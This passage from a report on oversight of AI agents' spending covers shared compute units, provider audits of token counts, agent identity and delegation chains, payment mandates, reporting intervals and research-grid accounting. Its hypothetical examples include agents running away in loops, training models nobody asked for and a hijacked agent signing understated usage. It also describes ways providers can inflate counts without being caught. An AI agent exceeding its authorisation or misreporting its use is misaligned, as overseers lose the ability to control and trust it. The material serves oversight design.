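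To test the unit, they simulated five customers who shared four models. They divided each customer's share of the total bill by its share of processor time, then divided the highest result by the lowest, so perfectly fair billing would score 1. Counting all tokens equally scored 7.36 and RIUs scored 2.39. The RIU score was well above 1 because the unit assumes that a model serves 32 requests together, while these models averaged only 5 to 19. The correction for actual traffic lowered the score to 1.06.

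These three figures come from a simulation that replays recorded traffic and is calibrated with hardware measurements, not from measurements of real customers. The RIU derives from the same theory of computing costs as the simulation, which makes close agreement more likely. The hardware evidence is narrower. On three graphics cards, estimates that accounted for actual traffic were within 9% of measured energy use for the reference model, while estimates that assumed fixed traffic were off by up to 70.5%. For a second model, the error reached 26% even with the correction for traffic. This test consisted of eight runs of 150 seconds each.

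The researchers also simulated operators settling accounts in RIUs, but no group of operators uses the unit yet. It also covers only model calls, so RIUs cannot be added to hours of rented processor time or to a freelancer's fee.

### Money as the common unit

Spending can be measured alongside all of these. Every seller already prices what it sells, and the firm in the four-seller example needed only four dollar figures to see that its agent had overspent. Money is also the right thing to measure for a runaway task, because the principal's loss is the bill. A principal who can afford to lose $200 a day can keep that limit even if prices change.

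Spending is a worse guide to how much an agent has done, because AI is rapidly getting cheaper. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. The longer report behind that article, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), puts the fall at about 47% a quarter since 2023, across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill.

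At that rate, an agent could do 13 times as much work after one year without triggering an alert set at $100 a day, and 169 times as much after two. To allow only the original amount of work, somebody would have to lower the alert to $7.69 after one year and to 59 cents after two. A fixed spending limit that once stopped an agent from running a large operation could later allow one.

But bills do not necessarily fall with prices. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a slower decline in the price of a given level of performance, 5- to 10-fold a year, while running the most advanced models was becoming 3 to 18 times more expensive. An agent that always uses the newest model might therefore exceed a fixed spending limit while doing its ordinary job, and one that stays with last year's model could do far more than before without reaching the limit. If records include the model's name and token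 counts as well as the price, a reviewer can distinguish these cases.

Some use also has no per-unit price. A flat monthly subscription costs the same whether an agent makes ten calls or ten thousand, and free credits can make heavy use show up as zero spending.

### Whether the seller's count is right

A customer who buys model calls can count only the text that comes back, unlike a home carrier, which can often count roaming data itself. Many models also produce hidden reasoning, which the provider charges for but does not show. In *Token Inflation*, Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied three proposed methods for auditing token counts and found that a dishonest provider could defeat all of them, because each relied on evidence that the provider supplied or could influence.

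One method has the provider commit to its hidden reasoning in blocks, and checks whether the blocks are relevant to the answer. The researchers appended copies of the genuine reasoning, which were as relevant as the original. This inflated the count by an average of 1,469% without detection, which would turn a $100 charge for reasoning into about $1,569. Another method estimates the length of the hidden reasoning from the question and answer. The researchers raised its estimates by 247% by tampering with the data used to train the estimator.

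Overcharging was possible even when the customer could see all the text, because the same text can be split into tokens in more than one way. The third method compares reported counts with expected ones over many requests. The researchers added 10,000 tokens to every tenth request and subtracted 41 from each of the others, which kept the test statistic below its alarm level even though the total rose by 50.85%. These experiments show that providers could overcharge but are not evidence that any provider does.

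An accurate count can also mislead if the provider has padded the model's answers. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, showed that a provider could do this secretly, for example with a hidden instruction. Each of their five techniques made answers more than ten times as long on average, while accuracy fell by an average of only 1.88 percentage points. To detect padding, they ask each question twice, once with an added request for a longer answer. The request has little effect on a model that is already padding its answers. The test flagged 7 of 15 commercial services, though the researchers caution that this does not prove deliberate manipulation.

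These forms of cheating all make an agent appear to use more than it needed, because the provider earns more that way. They are therefore more likely to cause false alarms than to hide a runaway agent. Inflating every count by the same proportion would not cause false alarms if the reviewer compared the agent with its own past use at the same provider. But inflation that started suddenly would look just like a runaway task.

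### Whether the model is the one named

Comparing records also depends on the model's name being correct, since a small model uses much less computation per million tokens than a large one. The name is most likely to be wrong when access is bought through a reseller. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten commercial gateways, which resell access to several companies' models. A classifier recognised 97% of responses from the official GPT-5 service as GPT-5. At nine gateways that offered the same model, the share ranged from 13% to 97%. Billing was more reliable. For GPT-4o, eight of the ten gateways charged what their published prices and reported token counts implied, while the other two overcharged by 7.6% and 62.8%.

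In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied unofficial resellers that offer access to AI models in countries where the original companies do not sell it. Of 24 endpoints (addresses that each offered a named model), 45.83% failed a test of the model's identity. The endpoints belonged to three popular services, so the figure is weak evidence about the rest of the market, and a failed test does not prove intent to deceive.

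A reseller might also divert only some requests to a cheaper model. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, detect this by asking for random numbers, since each model has its own biases in picking them. Suppose that 2% of the genuine model's answers look suspicious and 42% of the cheaper model's do. If 14% of a reseller's answers look suspicious, it is diverting about (14 − 2) / (42 − 2), or 30%, of requests. Among pairs of models that were different enough to test, the method detected 30% diversion 85% of the time, with false alarms in 1.7% of cases. It also flagged 14 of 15 pairs of providers that offered the same model, because they ran it with different numerical precision or software, so a flag is a reason to ask questions but does not prove fraud.

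Stronger guarantees need the provider's cooperation. Hoque and colleagues suggest counting tokens inside secure hardware that signs a receipt. This would establish the count for visible text, but for hidden reasoning the receipt would also have to prove that the model generated the tokens. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) addresses missing and duplicate records. An intermediary could bill one genuine call twice and leave out another, and every receipt on the bill would still be valid. In the paper's system, the intermediary and the model provider both sign each call when the provider accepts it, and an auditor checks that every accepted call has exactly one receipt. This added 54 to 66 milliseconds of processing per request, and the auditor rejected all 1,600 attempted attacks. However, the auditor can find a missing call only if someone kept the signed acceptance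 and submits it.

A missing record matters more for oversight than for billing. If an intermediary bills one call twice and omits another at the same price, the customer pays the right amount, but the omitted call might be the one a reviewer needed to see.

### How precise detection has to be

A 5% measurement error on a million-dollar invoice amounts to $50,000 and would probably cause a dispute, but the same error hardly matters for detecting a runaway agent. If different sellers' readings for the same amount of work can differ by a factor of up to e, a reviewer has to set the alert at e times the lowest reading that normal work might produce to avoid false alarms. An agent is then certain to trigger the alert only if it does more than e times the normal amount of work.

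The simulated billing scores give a rough illustration. If e were 7.36, as with plain token counts, an alert would be certain only once the agent exceeded 7.36 times its normal work. The threshold would be 2.39 times with RIUs and 1.06 times with the traffic correction. A loop that multiplies an agent's use a hundredfold would stand out under any of these measures, but a tripling would be certain to stand out only with RIUs or the traffic correction. Comparing an agent with its own past use removes much of the error if the model, and therefore the tokeniser, stays the same.

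An agent's normal spending also varies from day to day, which can hide unauthorised work. Suppose an agent spends $30 of its $200 daily budget on training a model that nobody asked for. If its legitimate spending ranges from $120 to $170 a day, the total will often still fall within that range. A meter accurate to the cent would not reveal the training, but a record that the agent had rented a type of processor it did not normally need might.

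## Tying usage to an agent and to someone responsible

An accurate usage reading is of little use to a reviewer who cannot tell which agent caused it. Most sellers identify a customer by an API key (a secret string that software sends with each request) or by a payment card. Both identify an account, which many agents can share. *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a design for identifying agents and tracing what they do, lists this among the threats to agent networks. When a job passes through several agents, its costs are attached to keys rather than to the agents or the people who authorised the work.

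Suppose twenty agents share a key and each normally spends $10 a day. If one gets stuck in a loop and spends $100, the seller sees the account's total rise from $200 to $290 but cannot tell which agent is responsible. Blocking the key would stop all twenty. A firm can already fix this easily by giving each agent its own key. However, anyone who copies a key can use it, whereas a SIM's secret stays on the card. A key also identifies only whoever pays for the call. If the firm's agent hires another company's agent, which calls a model with that company's key, the model provider's record identifies that company and not the firm that wanted the work done.

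Acharya points out that one agent may handle thousands of orders in a billing period, so identifying the agent does not reveal the task either. This matters most when an agent uses an approved account for an unapproved purpose.

### One model call in the accounting draft

The usage-accounting draft that Zhang and colleagues submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the internet's main standards body, has a place for the agent, the principal and the task. It defines four kinds of object:

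- An accounting context identifies a task and groups the records that belong to it. It can also name the agent, the principal and the policy or quota that applies.
- A metering profile sets out what to measure, in what unit and by what method, and what evidence each record needs.
- A usage event record describes one event, such as a model call or a hand-off to another agent.
- An evidence reference points to something that supports the record, such as a signature, a receipt or proof of authorisation.

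In the draft's example, an agent is diagnosing a fault in a mobile network. At 06:12:45 on 7 May 2026 it calls a language model, and a gateway, an intermediary that handles the agent's traffic, writes this record:

| Field | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| Context | The fault-diagnosis task, valid from 06:00 to 12:00 |
| Observed by | The gateway |
| Agent | "core-network-diagnosis" |
| Model | "diagnosis-llm-v1" |
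| Tokens | 1,832 input, 412 output and 960 reasoning, 3,204 in total |
| Status | Completed |
| Sequence | Number 38, with a hash of the previous record |
| Evidence | A receipt |

A hash is a short code computed from a record, and it changes if the record changes. A reviewer can therefore detect tampering with record 37, which covers the agent's use of a log-analysis tool two seconds earlier. The reviewer can also see that a record is missing if 37 and 39 arrive without 38.

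The example record does not identify a principal. The draft calls for that field only when policy permits, so a record can comply without identifying anyone responsible. The gateway writes the record, but the token counts come from the model provider, so the gateway cannot verify the counts for reasoning it did not receive.

A record sent to another organisation must identify the gateway or organisation that vouches for it and respect the privacy limits in the context. The recipient must not treat a record as verified just because it has the right format. Organisations may send summaries instead of individual records. If they have no compatible metering profile, a gateway may refuse the interaction, keep its records internal or send only a minimal summary. Refusing is the only safe choice for oversight, because the other two let the agent continue while most of the detail stays with one organisation.

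A correction must identify the original record and indicate whether it replaces, amends, reverses or annotates that record. A dispute record should list the contested records, the reason, the evidence and the current status. The draft has no rules on who decides a dispute or who bears the loss, whereas roaming agreements settle both.

The draft also excludes prices, invoices, settlement, a mandatory file format and a complete system for issuing identities. The last omission is the most serious for attribution, because the agent's name in a record is only as reliable as whoever assigned it. The draft warns that an accounting context does not prove authorisation unless it refers to evidence that others can verify.

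The draft by Zhang and colleagues has little formal standing. In July 2026 it was still in its first version, and no IETF group backed it. It was due to expire on 8 November 2026, and no second version seems to have appeared, although a late renewal is possible. All five authors work for the Chinese company AsiaInfo. In *Billing for intelligence*, the company's chief executive, Ouyang, presents agent accounting as a commercial opportunity, because existing billing systems count minutes and monthly subscriptions, while agents will make tiny transactions within milliseconds.

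### Carrying a cost back to the first principal

InterSAGE supplies the identity system that the accounting draft lacks. Each agent gets an identity card, a credential signed by a registry that ties the agent to its developer, code, operator and runtime environment. The card also sets the upper limit on what the agent may ever do. When an agent calls a model, the usage record lists the agent, the session, the provider, the model, the token counts and the time. The record also contains the agent's signature and a delegation chain, which lists in order who authorised whom.

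Suppose a firm's purchasing agent, A, creates a research agent, B, which creates a translation agent, C. C sends 8,000 tokens to a model and gets 2,000 back, which costs 10 cents. C's usage record lists the cards of A, B and C in that order. A reviewer checks C's signature, confirms that A authorised B and B authorised C, and finds the operator's name on A's card. The reviewer can then attribute the 10 cents to that operator, however many agents come in between. C's permissions cannot exceed B's, and its card cannot outlast B's. If the operator revokes A's card, B and C lose theirs too.

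A call is harder to trace when the firm has subcontracted the work to another company. In InterSAGE, a new agent belongs to the same tenant (roughly, the same customer organisation) as the agent that created it, and an agent cannot delegate to another tenant. Suppose A instead hires agent X from a translation agency. The two agents check each other's cards and open a session limited to the permissions they share. When X calls the model, the delegation chain in its record leads back to the agency, not to the firm. The record also includes the session's identifier, so a reviewer could trace the call to the firm, but only if the agency looks up who was on the other side of that session. If the agency had subcontracted the work again, the reviewer would need the next company's help as well. The delegation chain alone therefore cannot attribute costs across organisations, which Zou and colleagues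 present as a use of their design.

Acharya proposes a chain of attribution tokens (unrelated to text tokens) that crosses between organisations. The firm issues a signed token at the start of each piece of work. Every agent that passes work on issues a new token linked to the previous one, and an auditor can check the links without trusting whoever keeps the usage records. The token can also carry the remaining budget, so an agent that has spent $60 of $200 can pass on no more than $140. However, each agent calculates the remainder itself, so this cap depends on honest reporting. The chain also breaks if any company removes the token from its requests.

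Neither proposal has much supporting evidence yet. *InterSAGE* is a position paper that leaves performance measurements and simulated attacks to later work, and Acharya's simulations do not cover the signed tokens. InterSAGE's link to a responsible person may also be weak, because the system verifies the operator through a login with a service such as Google or GitHub. This shows who controls an online account, but not necessarily who is responsible for the agent.

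### What a payment mandate proves

A mandate is a statement from a principal that an agent may make certain payments. GLEIF's *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026) proposes to link such mandates to registered companies. GLEIF is the foundation behind the Legal Entity Identifier, a worldwide system of identification codes for companies and other organisations. Under its proposal, a company's treasury officer could give an agent a signed credential that allows payments to certain suppliers, up to a set amount and until a set date. A supplier could then trace the signatures from the agent through the officer to the company.

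GLEIF also describes the Agent Payments Protocol, which Google announced in 2025. In that protocol, a mandate either confirms a single purchase or lets the agent buy under rules the user approved in advance.

Mandates provide evidence of permission, which usage records lack. With mandates, agents also don't need to hold their principals' bank logins, which a bank's terms may forbid customers to share. If sellers required mandates, a thief with only a stolen card number could not use it to pay through an agent.

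But GLEIF distinguishes between a mandate's text, which stays fixed once issued, and its state, such as how much of a limit the agent has already used. In the four-seller example, suppose the firm gives its agent a signed mandate to spend up to $200 a day. Each seller correctly verifies the signature, sees that a $60 purchase is within the limit and accepts it, but the four purchases total $240. Payment card systems deal with a similar problem by checking the available funds at each transaction. GLEIF notes that on open payment systems, no single intermediary keeps a comparable record of how much authority an agent has left.

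A mandate also proves little about how an agent will use what it pays for. An agent allowed to rent processors for software testing can make the same payment and use them to train a model that nobody asked for. Similarly, Zou and colleagues exclude from InterSAGE's scope cases where someone tricks an agent into misusing permissions it really has.

GLEIF's proposal is a working paper that outlines pilot projects but reports no results. GLEIF also has an interest in the outcome, because the scheme would rely on GLEIF's own identifiers.

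### Identifiers for agents

Chan and colleagues, who suggest that sellers turn away agents without a trusted identifier, do not specify what the identifier must contain. Another IETF draft, *A Trust and Authentication Framework for Cross-Domain Agent-to-Agent Communications* (King, Ramdhany and Liu, 2026), requires an identifier to single out one running agent. The identifier should stay the same when the agent's cryptographic keys change, and it should allow the agent to be linked to an accountable operator. When an agent acts for someone else, its credentials must identify both the agent and its principal.

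It is unclear what counts as the same agent over time, because a developer may replace the model, add tools or change the instructions, and one agent may consist of several others. GLEIF therefore suggests that verifying what an agent was allowed to do, and who allowed it, may be more practical than giving it a permanent identity. This verification is enough for sending a bill or deciding who is responsible. But a reviewer comparing an agent's usage with its past usage has to know that the records belong to the same agent, and a new mandate for every job would not show this.

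Privacy is a further objection. If a reviewer can use an identifier to combine an agent's purchases from four sellers, the sellers can use it to pool what they know about their customer. Zhang and colleagues warn that linking records for audits also enables tracking, and recommend that organisations limit, rotate or disguise the identifiers. GLEIF gives the example of a bank whose agent buys credit reports and sanctions checks. Those purchases could reveal the deals that the bank is considering. An agent could show each seller a different pseudonym, with only its home organisation holding the list that connects them. The home organisation could still add up the agent's purchases, but anyone else would need its cooperation, which a dishonest organisation would not give.

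Identifying agents also takes time and money. GLEIF expects agents to work in groups, on many small tasks and often for short periods, so companies would have to issue and revoke credentials frequently. It doubts that systems that need an outside certifier at every step could keep up. In InterSAGE, two agents that deal with each other directly need at least two registry lookups before they start work. Such checks might cost more than a purchase worth a fraction of a cent. Early adopters would gain little, since an identifier is most useful once many sellers ask for it.

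Finally, an agent can omit its identifier and pose as a human customer. A seller that refused all customers without agent identifiers would turn away people too, unless it made them prove they were human. If most legitimate agents carried identifiers, a seller might reasonably suspect a customer that made a thousand requests a minute without one, but it still would not know whose agent it was. Identifiers therefore help most with agents whose operators are willing to identify them, including honest firms that want early warning of runaway tasks.

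### Where attribution breaks down

Attribution can fail even when a company wants to identify its own agents. Acharya lists four ways this happens: calls that bypass the meter, lost context, shared pools and late invoices. To measure some of the effects, Acharya simulated 20,000 business transactions with 109,792 model calls and recorded which transaction each call really belonged to. Acharya chose the failure rates rather than observing them in real companies, so the results show how the errors arise but not how common they are.

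Calls can bypass the meter, for example when a team buys directly from a model vendor with a company card instead of going through the company's gateway. The company can detect this by subtracting the usage it logged from the usage on its bills, after allowing for price changes, timing and idle capacity. In the simulation, unlogged calls made up 6.56% of the bill in the most severe case, and this method recovered 6.33%. However, the company learns only which provider and product were used, not which agent made the calls. The method also misses agents that pay from their own wallets.

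Some software does not forward the labels that tie a call to a task. When a call passes through such software, Acharya's system relies on other clues, such as order numbers and the times of events. Even when every call lacked the main tracking label, the system matched 99.8% of spending to a transaction, but it assigned 4.44% of spending to the wrong one. That error was 14.21% when 40% of calls kept their labels but the company's business software supplied no order or case numbers.

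The company can require stronger evidence before it assigns a cost. In one set of simulations, a stricter threshold cut wrongly assigned spending from 7.57% to zero but left 15.6% of spending in a general pool. Such a pool is acceptable in accounting if it is clearly labelled, but both kinds of error are more serious for oversight. A wrong match can cast suspicion on an agent that did nothing unusual, and unauthorised use can easily go unnoticed in unassigned spending.

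Shared pools are difficult to attribute because many agents draw on something the company pays for as a whole. Suppose a company reserves computing capacity for $3,000 a month and divides the cost by the number of calls. Each call costs 1 cent in a month with 300,000 calls and 3 cents in a month with 100,000. An agent that makes 10,000 calls in both months appears to triple its spending from $100 to $300, although only the other agents' usage changed. Recording the cost of idle capacity separately avoids this false signal.

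Invoices often arrive weeks after the work. Until then, the company has to price its recorded usage at estimated rates and cannot search its bills for calls that bypassed the meter. The delay matters less for attributing logged calls, because the company can identify the agent from the log as soon as the call is made.

### What a signature proves

A valid signature on a usage record shows that someone with the right key signed it and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the figures were correct when it was signed. If the key was stolen, the signature identifies the key's owner instead of the thief.

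Zou and colleagues go further and argue that if an agent's signature and identity card are valid, the agent performed the recorded action. They assume that the registry is honest and that the protected component holding the agent's key never signs without authorisation. They accept that if an attacker takes over the agent, the guarantee covers only records made before then.

Suppose a hijacked agent uses 50,000 tokens and asks the protected component to sign a record of 5,000. Unless that component counts the tokens itself, the record will have a valid signature and the wrong number. Linking records by their hashes would not help, because the links reveal changes to old records but not events that nobody recorded. The links also don't reveal that someone has deleted the most recent records, because the remaining links are still valid.

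To check the content, a reviewer needs evidence from another party that observed the same event, ideally one with the opposite interest. A buyer gains from a low count and a seller from a high one, so a count signed by both is more credible than one signed by only one of them. Du and colleagues' system for detecting missing receipts relies on this principle. Two signatures add much less credibility if the buyer and the seller both want to hide the sale.

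## Comparing records between organisations in time to act

A record that buyer and seller have both signed helps oversight only if it reaches someone who can add it to the agent's other spending before the money is gone. In the four-seller example, every record was accurate and named the right firm, but nobody had all four in time. Organisations could fix this in three ways:

- **Direct reporting.** Each seller sends its usage records to the home organisation, which adds them up. The firm would see the total pass $200 during the day and could stop the agent.
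- **A clearing house.** It combines the sellers' records and passes the totals to each home organisation.
- **Prior approval.** Each seller asks the home organisation before it provides anything, and the home organisation deducts the cost from a single balance. After three purchases of $60, only $20 would be left, so the firm would refuse the fourth.

As in roaming, a clearing house would spare each company from connecting separately to every other. It can also see patterns that no home organisation can. Suppose a thief steals keys from 100 firms and spends $50 a day on each firm's key. Each firm might overlook $50, but a clearing house that can lawfully pool the records would see $5,000 a day of similar purchases. Wen, Li and Wu (2026), in *Capability Internet*, suggest that providers also record consumption against a shared task reference, so that whoever receives the records can group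 purchases by task. They propose ways to test their design but report no tests.

### How often sellers must report

If sellers report at fixed intervals, the worst case is an agent that starts overspending just after a report. An agent that can spend at most R dollars an hour can then spend R × T dollars during an interval of T hours. If the home organisation can accept a loss of at most L dollars, R × T must not exceed L, so:

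T ≤ L / R

The reporting interval must not exceed the acceptable loss divided by the maximum spending rate. At an invented rate of $50,000 an hour, the possible loss is $1.8 million if sellers report every 36 hours, $200,000 if they report every four hours and about $264 if they report every 19 seconds. To limit the loss to $1,000, they would have to report at least every 72 seconds.

Aun and colleagues get the 19 seconds by applying the rule to operators that serve each other's customers. They assume four graphics cards that can together do about 5,100 Reference Inference Units of work a second, and an acceptable loss of 100,000 units. They contrast the 19 seconds with the four hours that carriers allow for roaming call records.

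The rule leaves out reaction time. If the firm needs ten minutes to stop the agent after a report arrives, exposure with 19-second reports rises from $264 to about $8,600. Very frequent reports are therefore worthwhile only if software can stop the agent automatically.

The maximum rate must also cover all sellers together. If an agent can spend $50,000 an hour at each of four sellers, the reporting interval that limits the loss to $1,000 falls from 72 seconds to 18. A home organisation that doesn't know how many sellers its agent can use cannot calculate a safe interval. Sellers could instead limit how fast each customer spends. With a combined limit of $500 an hour, reports every four hours would limit exposure to $2,000.

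Hardware speed limits how fast an agent can use computing, but payments have no such limit, and an agent could send $50,000 in a single transfer. When one payment exceeds the acceptable loss, even frequent reporting comes too late, so the home organisation has to approve such payments in advance.

### A simulated settlement between three operators

Aun and colleagues simulated reporting between three operators. The operator serving a customer checks with the home operator, which holds the customer's balance, and then reports usage at fixed intervals. One customer opened 7,144 sessions across the three operators. These sessions could overdraw the balance because the home operator had not yet received each operator's latest usage.

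| Reporting interval | Largest overdraw, as a share of the balance | On a balance of $200 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1.1% | $2.20 |
| 19 seconds | 4.4% | $8.80 |
| 4 hours | 603% | $1,206 |

Checking the balance at home therefore limited the overdraw but did not prevent it. The percentages would differ for a customer with a larger balance or slower use. The overdraw grew more slowly than the interval, probably because the simulated customer had limited work to run.

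The simulation also showed that accurate settlement can delay records. The operators used different versions of the table that converts model calls into common units. Without conversion to one version, settled amounts were wrong by 448% at the 95th percentile. Records that kept the details of each request could be converted exactly, but only if the table covered the model used. In this deliberately difficult scenario, nearly all records that crossed between operators had to wait because the table did not cover their models. A home organisation looking for runaway agents should receive such records immediately, even without a final figure, just as carriers send fraud warnings separately from billing files.

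The researchers tested no deployed operators, so the results show how overdraw depends on delay but not how reliably real companies would report every 19 seconds.

### Approving spending in advance

Prior approval can fail when messages are lost. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which a coordinating agent has permission to make two purchases and assigns one to each of two workers, A and B. B makes its purchase. A sends a payment request, but the reply is lost. The coordinator assumes that A has failed and reassigns A's purchase to B, which makes it. A's original payment then goes through, so the agents have made three purchases with permission for two.

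The proposed solution is to keep an uncertain charge reserved until there is proof that the payment succeeded or can no longer happen. Waiting for a set time is not enough to release it. Reserving the charge keeps spending within the budget but can stop honest work. If three requests that might cost $50 each receive no reply, $150 of a $200 budget is frozen, even if none of the purchases took place.

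A broken connection causes a similar problem. Suppose the firm has $60 left and two sellers, cut off from each other and from the firm, each receive a request for $60. Neither can tell whether the other has accepted. If both accept, the agent overspends, and if both refuse, it cannot use money it has. Zhu and Wang prove that a shared balance cannot stay available on both sides of such a break without the risk of overspending. The firm can avoid that risk by giving each seller a separate allowance beforehand. If it split $200 equally among four sellers, however, each would have $50 and none could accept a $60 purchase, even at the start of the day.

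The method also requires every purchase to pass through a gateway that checks the reservation and knows the most that the purchase could cost. If a provider reveals the cost only afterwards, the method cannot enforce a hard limit. Zhu and Wang point out that *Agent Contracts* checks spending between actions, so one expensive call can exceed the budget before the next check. They support their own method with proofs, automated checks of small cases, and experiments in which they crashed two cooperating programs at chosen moments. They did not test a production system.

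Approval also takes time. If each check takes 50 milliseconds, an agent that makes 2,000 calls a day waits 100 seconds in total. The firm can reduce this by granting money in portions, as carriers do with mobile data. With portions of $10, the agent needs about 20 approvals to spend $200, and the total can't exceed $200 because every portion comes out of the same balance. However, some unspent money may be held by sellers the agent no longer needs. An agent with $5 left at each of three sellers could not buy a $12 item at a fourth until those sellers returned the money.

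Detecting misuse after a purchase avoids delaying or refusing honest purchases, but it allows some losses. It suits small purchases made at a limited rate. Prior approval is more suitable when a single purchase could cause an unacceptable loss. A firm can use both by letting its agent make small purchases from an allowance, collecting the usage records afterwards, and approving large purchases one at a time.

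A clearing house adds a single point of failure to either method. If it stops for two hours, an agent that spends $50,000 an hour can spend $100,000 before its home organisation sees a record. If the clearing house also approves purchases, sellers must either turn away every agent that depends on it or let purchases through with no shared limit. Sellers could reduce the damage by reporting directly to home organisations during a failure and accepting only purchases covered by allowances they already hold. Empty reports, like the files carriers send when there is nothing to charge, would help home organisations notice the failure.

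### When no usage report arrives

A home organisation also needs a rule for counting usage that a seller never reports. *Nexus* (Chang, 2026), a paper on a platform for running agents, tests one such rule. The platform reserves the maximum authorised amount before a task starts, then charges that amount if the task succeeds but no cost report arrives. Chang ran seven cases with synthetic money, reserving 5 cents for each.

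| What happened | Charge |
|---|---|
| The task succeeded at a fixed price | 5 cents |
| The task succeeded and reported a cost of 3.21 cents | 3.21 cents |
| The task succeeded but sent no report | 5 cents |
| The task sent the same report twice | 3.21 cents |
| The task reported a cost and then failed | Nothing |
| The task tried to report more than the maximum | Nothing |
| The customer cancelled before the task started | Nothing |

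In 20 more runs, half through a web page and half through a programming interface, the platform again charged the expected amounts. The test of an excessive report was limited because the agent's software kit rejected the report before sending it, and a dishonest provider might not use that kit.

Charging the maximum means the home organisation never underestimates what its agent has spent, but it also gives the provider a reason not to report. In the test, a provider whose task cost 3.21 cents would have earned about 56% more by sending no report. Roaming rules instead make the visited carrier bear the cost of fraud when a record is late. A platform could count the maximum against the customer's budget but withhold payment until the report arrives, which would protect the budget without rewarding the provider for not reporting.

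Charges can also be correct without showing what an agent did. Chang cancelled tasks after the third of twelve steps. Programs that did not check for cancellation ran all the remaining steps, yet the platform charged nothing. In another experiment, a worker process failed and the task's steps ran twice, but the platform charged only once. Customers would probably consider both outcomes fair, but a reviewer who looked only at charges would miss all the work in the cancelled tasks and half of it in the repeated ones.

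### What reconciliation catches

Once records arrive, the home organisation can compare them with its own. If the firm's log shows 100 model calls costing $60, for example, the comparison would reveal some problems but not others.

| What happened | Firm's log | Seller's records | Does reconciliation reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seller lost a record | 100 calls | 99 calls | Yes |
| The seller recorded a call twice | 100 calls | 101 calls | Yes |
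| The seller inflated the cost | $60 | $75 | Yes |
| A thief used the firm's key | 100 calls | 140 calls | Yes |
| The agent used 30 of the calls for an unapproved purpose | 100 calls | 100 calls | No |
| Neither side recorded a call | 100 calls | 100 calls | No |

A difference between the two sets of records shows that something is wrong but not which side is right. The 40 extra calls might come from a thief, an employee who bypassed the firm's gateway, or a mistake by the seller. Someone still has to investigate, and matching individual calls is much easier if both sides use the same identifier for each call.

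Reconciliation misses unwanted use that both sides recorded correctly, such as the $30 spent on training a model that nobody asked for. Exchanging records faster would let the firm see that charge sooner, but the two records would still match.

### Shared accounting on research grids

Research institutions have exchanged usage records for more than twenty years. On a research grid, scientists run programs, called jobs, on computers that belong to many institutions. Users belong to collaborations, such as the CMS particle physics experiment at CERN, which are roughly equivalent to home organisations. The computing centres are the serving organisations. The grid that serves CERN's Large Hadron Collider has more than 243 centres in over 40 countries, according to TWGrid, a grid organisation in Taiwan.

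The Open Grid Forum's *Usage Record* defines a common format for exchanging records of jobs, storage and cloud use. It deliberately leaves open how organisations should use the records, send them or check that they are genuine. Having a standard did not immediately lead to common practice. In *EMI CPU Accounting Usage Record*, Guarise (2011) complained that four accounting programs in one European software project still used four different formats, which made it hard for them to work together.

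APEL, a system for collecting these records, reads the logs of each centre's job queue, adds the users' identities and writes records in the Open Grid Forum's format. *APEL for Accounting*, by Gordon and Pullinger, reports that APEL's central repository has operated since 2004 and came to hold data on 2.5 billion jobs, including records from other grids in Asia, Africa and the Americas. APEL shows that many institutions can pool usage records for years, even when they run different software.

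STFC, a British research council, checks for missing data with *APEL Data Validation*, which shows when each centre last published its records and whether they match the central copy. EGI, the European grid federation, requires centres to include each job in only one summary so that no job is counted twice.

*Operations structure for the management, control and support of the INFN-GRID/Grid.It*, by Aiftimiei, Argentati and colleagues, describes an Italian system that was closer to mobile roaming. It kept records on servers called Home Location Registers, the name mobile carriers use for their subscriber databases. The system copied the record of each completed job to one register for the user and another for the computing centre. A collaboration's managers could see what their members had used anywhere on the grid, and each centre could see who had used its machines.

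These systems mainly served to report and plan the use of shared computers. The Italian operators graphed use by centre and collaboration, and ran test jobs to find faults in the accounting. In 2012, EGI's accounting portal collected processor time and the number of jobs, but not how many succeeded, according to *Technical support for Life Sciences communities on a production grid infrastructure* (2012).

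Such reporting does not need to be fast. EGI's *Accounting Portal* updates the current month's figures once a day, and APEL counts only completed jobs. A job that runs for three days might therefore not appear until the fourth. Records can also lack the user's name, because EGI fills in "None" if a centre does not publish it.

Fermilab, an American physics laboratory, came closer to detecting runaway use when it rented computers from Amazon. *HEPCloud, a New Paradigm for HEP Facilities* (2017) describes a program that checked every hour how many machines were running and what they cost. Fermilab also tracked its remaining balance and set alarms for unexpectedly fast spending. At the invented rate used earlier, $50,000 could still be spent between hourly checks, but Fermilab could see what the machines cost while they were running.

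### Whether grid accounting exposed misuse

People have repeatedly misused research computers to mine cryptocurrency, which takes a great deal of processor time. No published case seems to show that shared usage accounting exposed the misuse.

In one case, an authorised user mined bitcoin at two supercomputing centres funded by the US National Science Foundation (NSF), according to the NSF Office of Inspector General's *Closeout Memorandum* (2021). One centre noticed unusual behaviour in the account on a weekend, including an open connection to a site abroad, and cut the connection. Fox News' *NSF suspends researcher who misused supercomputers to mine bitcoins* reports that the researcher used more than $150,000 worth of computing to produce bitcoin worth $8,000 to $10,000, and claimed to have been testing the computers. Because the account was valid, a correct usage record alone would not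 have shown that the work was unauthorised.

Outside attackers can avoid job accounting. EGI (2015) reported bitcoin mining at a centre where intruders had gained full control of a system. An intruder with full control can start a program outside the job queue, and APEL would not count it because it reads the queue's logs. CERN's *Computer Security* describes a centre where attackers took over dozens of servers and mined cryptocurrency for months. More frequent accounting reports would not have revealed the mining if it never went through the queue. The centre's physics output might have fallen, but maintenance or a lack of jobs could have caused the same drop.

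In May 2020, SecurityWeek reported a series of attacks on academic computing centres. EGI's security team linked the attacks to cryptocurrency mining with stolen login credentials. EGI (2020) said it had so far found no evidence of attacks on its own federation's centres.

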